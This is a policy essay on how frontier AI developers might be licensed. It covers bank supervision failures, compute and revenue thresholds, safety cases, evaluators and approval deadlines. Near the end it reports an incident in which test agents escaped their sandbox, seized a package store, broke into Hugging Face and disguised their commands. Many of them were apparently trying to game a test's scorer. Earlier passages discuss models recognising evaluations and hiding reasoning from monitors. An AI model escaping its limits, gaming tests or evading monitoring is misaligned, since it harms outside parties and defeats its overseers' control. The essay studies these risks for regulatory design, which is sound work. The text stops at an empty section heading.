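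Seven weeks after the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. Barr blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but he also wrote that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action".

Examiners rated SVB's management satisfactory and its liquidity strong every year from 2017 to 2021. They criticized its risk management in letters in 2019 and 2020 but left the ratings unchanged. The bank was making good profits, and the weaknesses had not yet cost it anything. Examiners reviewed liquidity only lightly because it looked like a low risk.

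SVB's assets passed $100 billion in early 2021, which moved it to a program for large banks with a bigger and more specialized team. In November 2021 the new team sent the bank six findings on liquidity, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. One was that the bank's main stress test, an estimate of the cash it would need in a crisis, did not assume that depositors would leave quickly. The team considered lowering the bank's governance rating at once. But the previous team had called the bank satisfactory only six months earlier, so the new team and other Federal Reserve staff decided that they lacked the evidence and postponed the rating. In May 2022, after another examination, they told SVB that its board, its risk management and its internal audit were all ineffective. They lowered the ratings on August 17, 2022, more than nine months after the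 liquidity findings.

Supervisors were still underestimating the danger. In the August letter they called the bank's liquid assets sufficient, although SVB's improved stress test had begun to show shortfalls that summer. By the end of August, the bank was about $18 billion short of what it would need over 30 days of stress. Its managers called this an "operational" shortfall, and supervisors accepted the description. In October the managers changed the test's assumptions, which cut the estimated need by roughly $13 billion without adding any cash.

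The new governance rating meant that supervisors would by default negotiate a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement in which a bank commits to fixing specific problems. The Federal Reserve was still drafting it when SVB failed, almost seven months after the rating. Staff in San Francisco and Washington, Federal Reserve lawyers and the California regulator all contributed to the text, and they had also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add to it.

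In interviews for the review, staff repeatedly said that policymakers had pressed them to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Supervisors were also short of resources. Between 2016 and 2022, the assets of American banks grew by 37 percent, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent. The hours that examiners spent on SVB fell during part of its rapid growth, and the pandemic led to canceled examinations.

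The dates are hard to dispute because they come from the written record. The explanation about pressure from policymakers is weaker, since it rests on staff accounts of a change in culture, not on a formal policy of restraint. The reviewers conceded that its effect on SVB was "difficult to judge". Barr had also taken office only in July 2022, so the policies in question were mostly his predecessor's. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) reached a compatible but narrower conclusion: supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth, the move between supervisory programs went badly, and examiners should have looked harder at the effect of rising rates on the bank's bonds.

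A witness disagreed about the remedy in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023). He argued that tougher supervision alone would not help, because examiners already had considerable powers and had focused on the wrong things. SVB's 31 open findings partly support his argument. By a rough count, 13 concerned information technology and data security, six concerned liquidity, and one concerned interest-rate risk. However, the liquidity findings were serious and well founded, and focusing on the right things would not have made anyone act on them faster.

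Secrecy made it easier for supervisors to delay. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2023), Federal Reserve officials considered removing Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, from the board of the San Francisco Fed while discussing a downgrade of the bank. They left him there, partly because removing him might have revealed the bank's condition to the market.

Founders bear the burden of proof when they apply for a bank charter, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors behaved as though the burden had shifted to them once the bank was open and profitable. An AI license could fail in the same way if a developer had to produce evidence only at the start and the regulator needed overwhelming evidence for everything it did afterward.

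### Licensing a company and licensing a plant

A reactor license covers one plant at one site. The evidence for granting it is mostly about the plant's design and equipment, and larger changes need an amendment. A bank charter belongs to a company, and the regulator grants it largely on the basis of who will run the company and how much money they will have. The bank can then make thousands of loans without asking permission for each. Silicon Valley Bank did not need a new charter when it quadrupled in size.

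A license for an AI developer could follow the banking model. The regulator would examine the company's managers, security and testing practices, and the license would cover the company's internal use of its models as well as the models it sells. New models would not have to wait for approval. But the regulator would depend on its examiners to notice when a new model was far more dangerous than anything the company had made when it got the license, and to act before they were certain. If each model needed its own license, as each reactor does, the developer would have to make its case again for every model. That would mean several reviews a year, and the regulator would have to decide how much a developer could change an approved model before it counted as a different one.

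## What would need a license, and which companies would be covered

A law could require a license for more than the company or its finished model. A license could apply at six or more points in a frontier model's development, from the acquisition of chips to any release of its weights. An early license can prevent more kinds of harm, but the regulator has less evidence for its decision because it can't test a model that hasn't been built.

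### From chips to published weights

A license to buy or operate large numbers of advanced chips could stop a secret project before it starts. The United States already licenses some chip exports, and the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports* bill would require a license by statute for certain chips. Domestically, the license could apply to large data centers. A Senate bill in the 2023–24 Congress defined a "covered data center" as one with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, roughly that of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Owners would apply once for each shipment or building. But this license would come too late for chips already sold, and it would give the regulator little information about what chip owners are training.

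A license for the company, like a bank charter, would let the regulator turn away a developer with weak security or dishonest managers. The company would apply once and renew every few years. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers will have to renew a disclosure statement every two years, although this registers them rather than giving them permission to operate. A company license would come too late for models trained before it was required. It also wouldn't stop a careful company from training a model that turns out to be dangerous.

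A training license would apply to each large training run, perhaps a few times a year for each developer. It could prevent thefts and accidents that happen before a model is finished, which a later license can't. It would come too late only to protect what the developer has already learned, such as a valuable training method that someone could steal. The regulator would have to base its decision on the developer's plans, its security and a forecast of the model's abilities. To provide better evidence, the AI policy researcher Shahar Avin suggests in *AI Regulation*, a flowchart of how the whole process might work, that the developer first train a small version and submit it to outside evaluators. The developer would then train larger versions step by step, with more checks, and stop if one showed unexpected risks. Avin acknowledges that his scheme does not deal with a model that becomes deceptive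 between two steps without warning.

Internal use often has no clear starting date, since employees may try out a model while it is still being trained. Requiring a license for internal use could stop a company from giving an untested model access to the company's code, research or security systems, but it would come too late to prevent the model from being stolen during training. The company could apply once per model, before first using it, but the risk changes with each new task, so the regulator would also have to monitor how the model is used afterward.

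A company would apply for a deployment license for each new model and each major update. The license lets the regulator test the finished model and keep a dangerous one from millions of users, some of whom would misuse it. By the time it applies, however, the company may have used the model internally for months. New York's law does not treat giving a model to outsiders as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A deployment license would need the same exception, or evaluators would have to wait for the approval that their tests were supposed to inform.

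Publishing a model's weights needs separate treatment because it is irreversible and anyone who downloads them can remove the model's safeguards. A license at this stage would come too late to prevent any earlier harm, and many companies would never apply for one. A 2025 bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal counts open publication as deployment, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that would regulate frontier developers without licensing them, treats the release of an existing model's weights as a substantial modification that requires a new risk assessment. This approach is better because a model that is safe enough behind a company's website may be unsafe as a download.

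### ControlAI's three licenses

A law can combine several of these stages. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes three licenses in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A developer would need a training license for any run above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to submit plans for reducing risks and for shutting down a system whose risks proved unacceptable. Cloud providers and data centers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second would need a compute license, which would require them to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application license and would have to declare the application's purpose. ControlAI has published a British version with the same licenses and thresholds.

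The compute threshold is very low, equivalent to about 100 H100 chips. A data center of that size would need more than three years at full capacity to perform 10^25 operations, so the license would cover many operators that could not train a frontier model on their own. But it would also make spreading a large training run over many small sites harder.

The application license would produce by far the most paperwork, because many businesses build on other companies' models. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for any application that closely resembles an existing one and does not significantly increase the model's capabilities. For most applicants that would amount to registration, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a significant increase. New York's law leaves out companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, because they are not frontier developers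 under the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### The case for regulating companies

The opposite approach is to regulate companies instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover the companies that develop the most powerful AI. They estimate that there are five to ten in the United States. They take no position on licensing, but their structure could support anything from disclosure duties to supervision as intensive as that of a nuclear plant.

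They argue that some of the danger comes from the company rather than from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two of its models may also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of their examples, a powerful model can act on its own but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, while a weaker model has that knowledge. A regulator that examined each model separately could miss the risk of combining them.

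Ball and Ramakrishnan also compare drugs with banking. After a drug ships, its maker does not usually do anything that makes it riskier, so it makes sense to approve each drug. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight, and they think AI is more like banking. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, so it is hard for a law to define a "new" model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have companies report at regular intervals and whenever they make a decision likely to increase capabilities substantially, whatever the company calls it.

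This works better for reporting than for licensing. A company that is unsure whether a decision is big enough to report can report it anyway with little effort. If the same decision needed permission, asking would delay the company by weeks or months, so it would have a strong reason to call the decision minor. A company license avoids this problem only if the company can then train and release models without asking again.

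### Five possible triggers

The law also has to say which models or companies are large or dangerous enough to need a license. Most laws start with training compute because a developer can estimate it before a run begins, and a training license needs a trigger that can be estimated that early. New York's definition of a frontier developer covers a developer that has started training and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. Avin notes that Anderljung and colleagues tentatively suggested 10^26 FLOP in 2023, while acknowledging that compute is a crude measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research shows that models above that threshold are especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

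A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares start-ups, but it doesn't measure danger. New York's legislature first chose a compute-spending test because most AI developers did not yet have much revenue, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The original law covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. An amendment in March 2026 replaced this test with one based on revenue.

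A test based on research spending would cover a rich laboratory that sells nothing. It is harder to apply to a conglomerate, which must decide how much of its engineering budget counts as AI. The FRONTIER Act would count money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company's accountants classify it. Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that this limits it to "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

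Of the possible triggers for requiring a license, tested capability is closest to the actual danger. MeriTalk reports that a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders would prohibit systems that surpass human intelligence. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office, a new agency would also monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage. But nobody can test a model before training it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one would bring it under the law. A capability trigger is therefore safer when another trigger already requires testing.

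The last option is a definition that moves with the best existing models. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. To make this workable, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. A moving definition doesn't become outdated and keeps the number of covered companies small. But a developer may not know in advance whether it will be covered, because that depends on what its rivals release. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon could also fall outside the definition once better models appear, even though it would be just as dangerous as before.

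### The thresholds in use

California's law took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and imposes heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York adopted the same two figures in its March amendment, and Illinois followed in July, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. The state and EU laws use these thresholds to impose duties such as disclosure and incident reporting, but they don't require a license.

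| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Company threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None |
| California, New York (from January 2027), Illinois | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending ("large"); more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion ("very large") |
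| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 FLOP | None found in published summaries |
| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP for training; 10^17 FLOP per second for data centers | None |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | None | More than $1 billion in AI research and development, spent last year or planned for this year |

None of the American bills has become law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

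### How a dangerous model can stay under the line

Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying 6 by the number of active parameters and by the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token, which in many models are only a fraction of the total. The 6 is there because each active parameter takes part in about six operations per token, two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

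Take a model with 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This model is 20 percent over the American line. Suppose better data and a better design let another developer reach the same capability with a third of the compute, or 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The American law wouldn't cover the second model, even though it would be just as dangerous. The second model would still be above the EU's line, but if efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for the same capability would fall below 10^25 FLOP a little over two years after the first model.

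A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time, as companies build larger data centers. Analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold can therefore end up covering models that are no longer remarkable while missing efficient ones that are dangerous.

Another problem is that the threshold leaves out compute used after training, which can also improve a model's performance. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

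Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, giving it much of the large model's ability with relatively little compute. Training a small model with 50 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is one-fortieth of the compute in the first example and well below even the EU's line. New York's original law covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The March amendment dropped that rule, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports.

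A developer can also stay under the American line by splitting the work among several models. Eight specialized models, each trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and connected by software, would together have used 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, but each would be under the line. Splitting one model's training into phases works less well, because the state laws add later training to the original run. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications as later training that counts. If the first phase takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later training adds 2 × 10^25, the model crosses the line.

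Even this count can be disputed. It is unclear whether to include work repeated after a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, or the compute that another model used to generate training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions have answers, but warn that states may answer them differently and that companies will try to stay just under the threshold.

### Can better drafting fix the threshold?

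One remedy is to let an agency update the number. ControlAI would give the job to a board of experts. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes bills, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The Constitution also limits how much Congress can leave to an agency.

The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department review its thresholds at least every two years, but would only let it raise them. The department would have to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the compute threshold, since more companies can then afford to cross it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, which the department could not do. A licensing law would need to let its agency both raise and lower the threshold. But a lower threshold would cover many harmless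 models along with the efficient ones, and no compute threshold accounts for how long a model reasons after training.

Another remedy is to combine triggers, but which companies are covered then depends on whether a company must meet every test or only one. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to meet both its revenue and its spending test. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would escape the heavier duties, even if it had trained the most capable model in the world. The state laws' revenue test has the same gap. A law that covered any company meeting either a compute test or a spending test would catch this laboratory, as well as a big spender whose models were all small. It would also catch some companies that pose little danger, so the regulator would need a quick way to exempt them.

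Covering the whole company solves more of these problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test covers a company that spends $2 billion a year on AI research, whether its models are large, distilled or split into eight. The company could try to divide its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labor law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be obvious in such a small industry. A spending threshold would also need fewer updates, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

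The weakness of a $1 billion spending threshold is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Someone could stay below it by distilling a leading model, or by reproducing one a few years later at a fraction of the cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no "very good answer" to this. They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and doubt that strict limits on possessing powerful models would work for long without international cooperation.

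## What an applicant must show, and who decides

A law can specify which companies must apply for a license and still leave open what they must show to get one. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the law could set a fixed rule that the developer must run four named tests and the model must score below a stated level on each. It could instead set a principle that the developer must keep that risk acceptably low. Or it could require the developer to write a safety case, as British nuclear operators do, and let the licensing authority decide whether the argument is convincing.

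### Rules, principles and safety cases

Rules are predictable and cheap to enforce because a company can tell whether it has followed them and an inspector can check. But whoever writes a rule has to know beforehand what a developer ought to do, and the rule has to be rewritten when the technology changes. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, add that companies may treat a rule as a box to tick or look for a way around it. They mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars fully controlled their emissions only when their software detected an official test.

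A legislature can adopt a principle before anyone knows the best way to satisfy it. Finding a way is then up to the developer, which probably knows more about its models than the legislature does. But a principle can leave it uncertain what counts as compliance. Two inspectors may disagree about whether a risk is acceptably low, and after an accident the developer and the regulator can each blame the other. A safety case makes such disputes easier to settle, because the developer has to write down what it means by "acceptably low" and which evidence supports its claim.

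Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, watching closely how developers apply them, and adding rules as good practice emerges. They suggest that developers submit a safety case before deploying a new frontier model, and that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Some requirements could be rules from the start, such as a list of the information developers must report about each model. They think it is too early for a rule that specifies which capabilities are dangerous and what a developer must do about each, because experts still disagree widely about the right safety measures.

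American nuclear regulation went the other way, from detailed rules toward principles. Its first regulators knew more than the industry did because reactors came out of a military program, as Schuett and colleagues point out, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry.

The advice therefore depends on whether regulators who can't yet write good rules can still tell a good safety case from a bad one. People are often good judges of work they couldn't do themselves, but they are worse at noticing omissions or resisting a confident explanation. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors accepted that an $18 billion shortfall was merely "operational", and bank supervision is a far older field than AI evaluation. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, but concede that this could favor either rules or principles, since a company may game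 a rule or abuse the freedom that a principle gives it.

The choice can differ between parts of an application. A regulator could probably write fixed rules for protecting model weights sooner than for model behavior, because computer security is an established field and the regulator can hire people to try to break in.

### One application from start to finish

*Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal that no government has adopted, describes in detail how an application might proceed. Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It first consults the regulator informally about which features of the model it could later show to be safe, then reports how much compute it plans to use. Any run above 10^26 FLOP needs authorization, and the regulator may also require it for a project slightly below that threshold if the design is unusual.

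The case then goes to a board of senior inspectors and officials from the agency, along with independent machine-learning experts. The company sends the board the model's design and training data, a timetable, its safety measures, and details of the security at every place that will hold the weights. It must also forecast, with a margin of error, what the model will be able to do at several points during training. For example, it might predict that the model will solve 40 to 50 percent of a set of programming problems a quarter of the way through training. The forecast determines how much security the company needs. The company loses money if it forecasts too high, because it pays for protection it doesn't need, or too low, because it may have to stop in the middle of an expensive run.

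Once the board agrees, training begins, and the company tests the model at the agreed points. If a result falls outside the forecast, the company must revise its later forecasts and may have to tighten security. The board could halt the run if, for example, the model matched the best existing models after a third of its training and was likely to improve much further.

During the several months of training, the regulator and the company write two documents. The certification basis lists everything the company must show before it may deploy the model, and the certification plan describes the experiments that would show it. Both come from aviation, where the requirements are exact. Once a two-engine airliner is 400 feet above the runway, it must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent. Its emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. When a design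 has features that the standard rules don't cover, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adds special conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them.

After training, the company runs the experiments and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the company which ones. It may also run its own tests. If the model fails a requirement, the company can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat much of the testing, or ask permission for narrower uses. An approval lists the permitted uses, and every other use is illegal. Testing and incident reporting continue after release.

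This schedule saves time because the regulator does much of its work while the company is training its model. But the hardest part is the certification basis, and *Certified Safe* does not write one. It asks that every requirement have a test that reliably distinguishes models that meet it from models that don't. Aviation has such tests because engineers have spent a century learning how aircraft crash. For AI, the proposal accepts requirements whose tests will "soon exist" and suggests that the first lists of requirements may have to rely more on principles. An early application would then look much like a safety case.

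### Why drug approval works

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the other common model for AI licensing. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask what makes drug approval possible and whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI.

Every patient in a drug trial takes the same molecule, so researchers can pool results from thousands of patients. But an AI model keeps changing, so a test result for last month's version may not apply to this month's. An unapproved drug is also fairly harmless on a shelf, whereas someone could steal and use an unapproved model.

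Drug regulators also know where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, and doctors can detect liver damage and count the cases. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent, so the regulator can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. The calculation assumes that future patients will resemble the ones in the trial. If a model gives no dangerous help in 3,000 test conversations, the same calculation is little use for estimating the risk from a person who spends weeks searching for the one request that works.

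Carpenter and Ezell use the economist Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities. They think the uncertainty about AI may be worse, because nobody can be sure the list is complete.

The FDA can also see that testing is taking place. A company must register an experimental drug before giving it to people, and hospitals and outside statisticians take part in the trials. AI developers do much of their testing privately. The FDA also doesn't have to catch every unapproved drug by itself, because insurers generally won't pay for one. The nearest equivalent in AI may be the cloud companies, which could notice a very large training run.

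Even drug regulators struggle to get companies to keep their commitments once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 commitments they had made to study those drugs further. But companies have a reason to behave well before approval, since they will soon seek approval for another drug. The same should be true of frontier developers, which release new models even more often.

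Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation of AI may not exist yet, though better tests and experience with lighter rules could create them. They see enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as the biggest obstacles. Enforcement looks easier to solve, at least while frontier training needs huge data centers, because a regulator can find a data center without understanding the model inside it.

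### The evidence an applicant could offer today

A developer's main evidence would be tests for dangerous capabilities. In some, the model answers expert questions about pathogens or software vulnerabilities, and in others it carries out a long task by itself. "Red teams" act as attackers and try to get past its safeguards. Finding no danger in these tests proves much less than finding one. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

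Some tests have also become too easy. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached "at least 16 hours". A minimum like that can show that a model is capable enough to need strict safeguards, but not that it is weak enough to do without them.

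A model may also recognize that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people. Carpenter and Ezell note the worry that training may teach a model to behave well in tests and differently in use. That would resemble Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, except that no engineer would have had to plan it.

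Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an overseer can also check a model by reading that reasoning for signs of deception. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, which is how well this kind of oversight catches misbehavior. An applicant whose safety case relied on reading the model's reasoning would have to show that the method still worked for its model. Researchers can also study a model's internal calculations directly, but in 2024 Carpenter and Ezell still considered it an open question whether this could reveal much about large models.

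No developer could meet a rule that literally required proof of safety. A regulator enforcing such a rule would have to refuse every frontier model or, more likely, accept weaker evidence and call it proof, which would mislead the public about what a license meant.

The law could instead require things an applicant can show. A developer can prove that it ran certain tests, that outsiders tried and failed to steal its weights, and that it can shut the model down. It may be able to show that a weak model falls far short of a dangerous capability. For a stronger model, it has to argue that the safeguards will hold, and the evidence for that is much less certain. The law should therefore specify who bears the burden of proof when a test is inconclusive. A measurement above the top of METR's scale would count against the applicant if the applicant bears the burden, but would give the regulator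 no ground for refusal if the regulator bears it.

### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

A regulator with imperfect tests will approve some models that are unsafe and reject some that are safe enough. Suppose 100 models come up for approval, of which 90 are safe enough and 10 are not. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Standard | Unsafe models approved | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|
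| Lenient | 6 of 10 | 2 of 90 |
| Moderate | 3 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| Strict | 1 of 10 | 36 of 90 |
| Moderate, with a better test | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 |

Moving from the lenient to the moderate standard stops three more unsafe models and refuses seven more safe ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong approval does more than 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3, times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Moving from there to the strict standard stops two more unsafe models and refuses 27 more safe ones, so a wrong approval would have to do more than 13.5 times as much harm. That is easy to believe of a model that might help someone start an epidemic, but much harder to believe of one that sometimes gives poor legal advice, so a single standard for every kind of harm would be a mistake.

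Carpenter and Ezell warn against the other extreme, in which imagining a catastrophe is enough to justify the most restrictive response. Regulators may already lean toward restriction, because the public hears about a wrongly approved model that causes a disaster but seldom learns that a refused model was safe. Only the better test in the last row reduces one kind of mistake without increasing the other.

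### Who reviews the application

The agency's own staff could review applications. They would answer to the public and could compare one developer's evidence with another's, but they are hard to recruit because AI companies pay much more. Schuett and colleagues would let regulators use outside experts at first, but want regulators to eventually be able to judge a safety case themselves.

Government institutes already employ some of the people a licensing agency would need. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work. No statute lets either of them refuse a release. A licensing agency could ask one of them to test each model, while the agency itself decided whether to grant the license. This would protect the scientists from political pressure over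 a refusal, but developers that now cooperate voluntarily might share less with an institute if its findings could lead the agency to deny them a license.

Both institutes have far fewer staff than a bank regulator. Carpenter and Ezell write that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. That seems far too high, since the FDIC and the OCC together had only about 10,000 employees in total, and the figure probably includes examiners who work for the banks. But even a few thousand examiners would be an enormous staff for an AI agency, which would have far fewer companies to examine, though harder questions to ask about each one.

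Private evaluators could add capacity faster. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to take part and met a heightened standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and wants different approaches to compete. His scheme is voluntary, but a licensing agency could use the same kind of body to review applications.

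A developer may choose the evaluator most likely to approve its model, which would push evaluators to compete by lowering their standards. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and government would oversee the private bodies. Aviation shows why that oversight must be rigorous. *Certified Safe* praises the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. But two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX abroad, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people after the FAA had left much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees.

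It would help if developers paid into a common fund and the agency chose the evaluator for each application. The evaluator would send its findings straight to the agency, so the developer could not suppress a bad report or replace its author. The agency would also need enough expertise to repeat some of the tests.

### When the deadline passes

Suppose the law gives the agency 90 days to decide on an application, each review takes one team all 90 days, and the agency has three teams. Five developers apply on the same day. When the deadline arrives, the agency has reviewed three applications and has not started the other two.

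If the law grants permission by default, two unexamined models go on sale. Developers would soon learn to apply when the agency was busiest and to send more documents than it could read. The agency could split its teams among all five applications, but each would then get 54 days of work instead of 90.

If the law refuses permission by default, the two developers have to wait, for a reason unrelated to their models. If five applications arrived every quarter, the agency would receive 20 in a year and finish 12. The first developer to apply in the second year would have eight applications ahead of it and wait six months for its review to begin. A legislature could also cut the agency's budget, either because it disliked AI and wanted to slow the whole industry or because it disliked regulation and wanted to discredit the agency.

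Congress has changed what happens when the FDA does not act on an application to sell a new drug. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend. In 1962 Congress gave the agency 180 days and ended automatic approval, so a company could no longer sell a new drug until the FDA approved it.

If the agency misses its deadline, refusal is the safer default for a new frontier model, because nobody can recall published weights and the harm from a wrong approval may be very large. Approval by default makes more sense for a small update to a licensed model, if the agency can still withdraw the approval. Either way, the agency needs a reason to finish on time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new fee caps provide one, since a late review costs the agency money but does not license the reactor. But that kind of penalty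 would make things worse for an agency that was late because it had three teams for five applications. That agency would need fees high enough to pay for two more teams, and it would still have to find qualified people to join them.

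## Inspection, suspension and the legal powers required

An agency grants a license based on the evidence it has at the time. Afterward, the developer may retrain the model, give it new tools or run thousands of copies at once. The license can therefore require the developer to report incidents, give notice of important changes and admit inspectors. The agency must also be able to penalize a developer that doesn't comply.

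An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is a useful test of these conditions because the company published a detailed timeline. OpenAI needed no license for what it was doing, so any account of what a license would have changed is partly guesswork.

### What the agents did, and when OpenAI knew

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and using other software. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company ran the tests in a sandbox that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and it switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents could install software from an internal package store.

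The warnings began two months before the attack, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note in the package store to request a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and to the agents' message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

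The package store crashed on July 4. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, repaired it and let the tests resume on July 7. The people leading incident response still did not understand the significance of the messages.

OpenAI agents were back on the internet by July 8. They found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had accidentally exposed. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another internal alert, OpenAI traced the breach to its agents on July 20 and told the public on July 21.

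Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, studied the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

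Some agents also learned to disguise the commands they ran. The researchers found small-scale disguises in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. An inspector relying on a company's records would have to allow for this.

OpenAI never intended to release the internal research model that did most of the damage, so a license required only for deployment would not have covered it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only a finished model could not have caught the problem either.

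### Which license condition could have caught it

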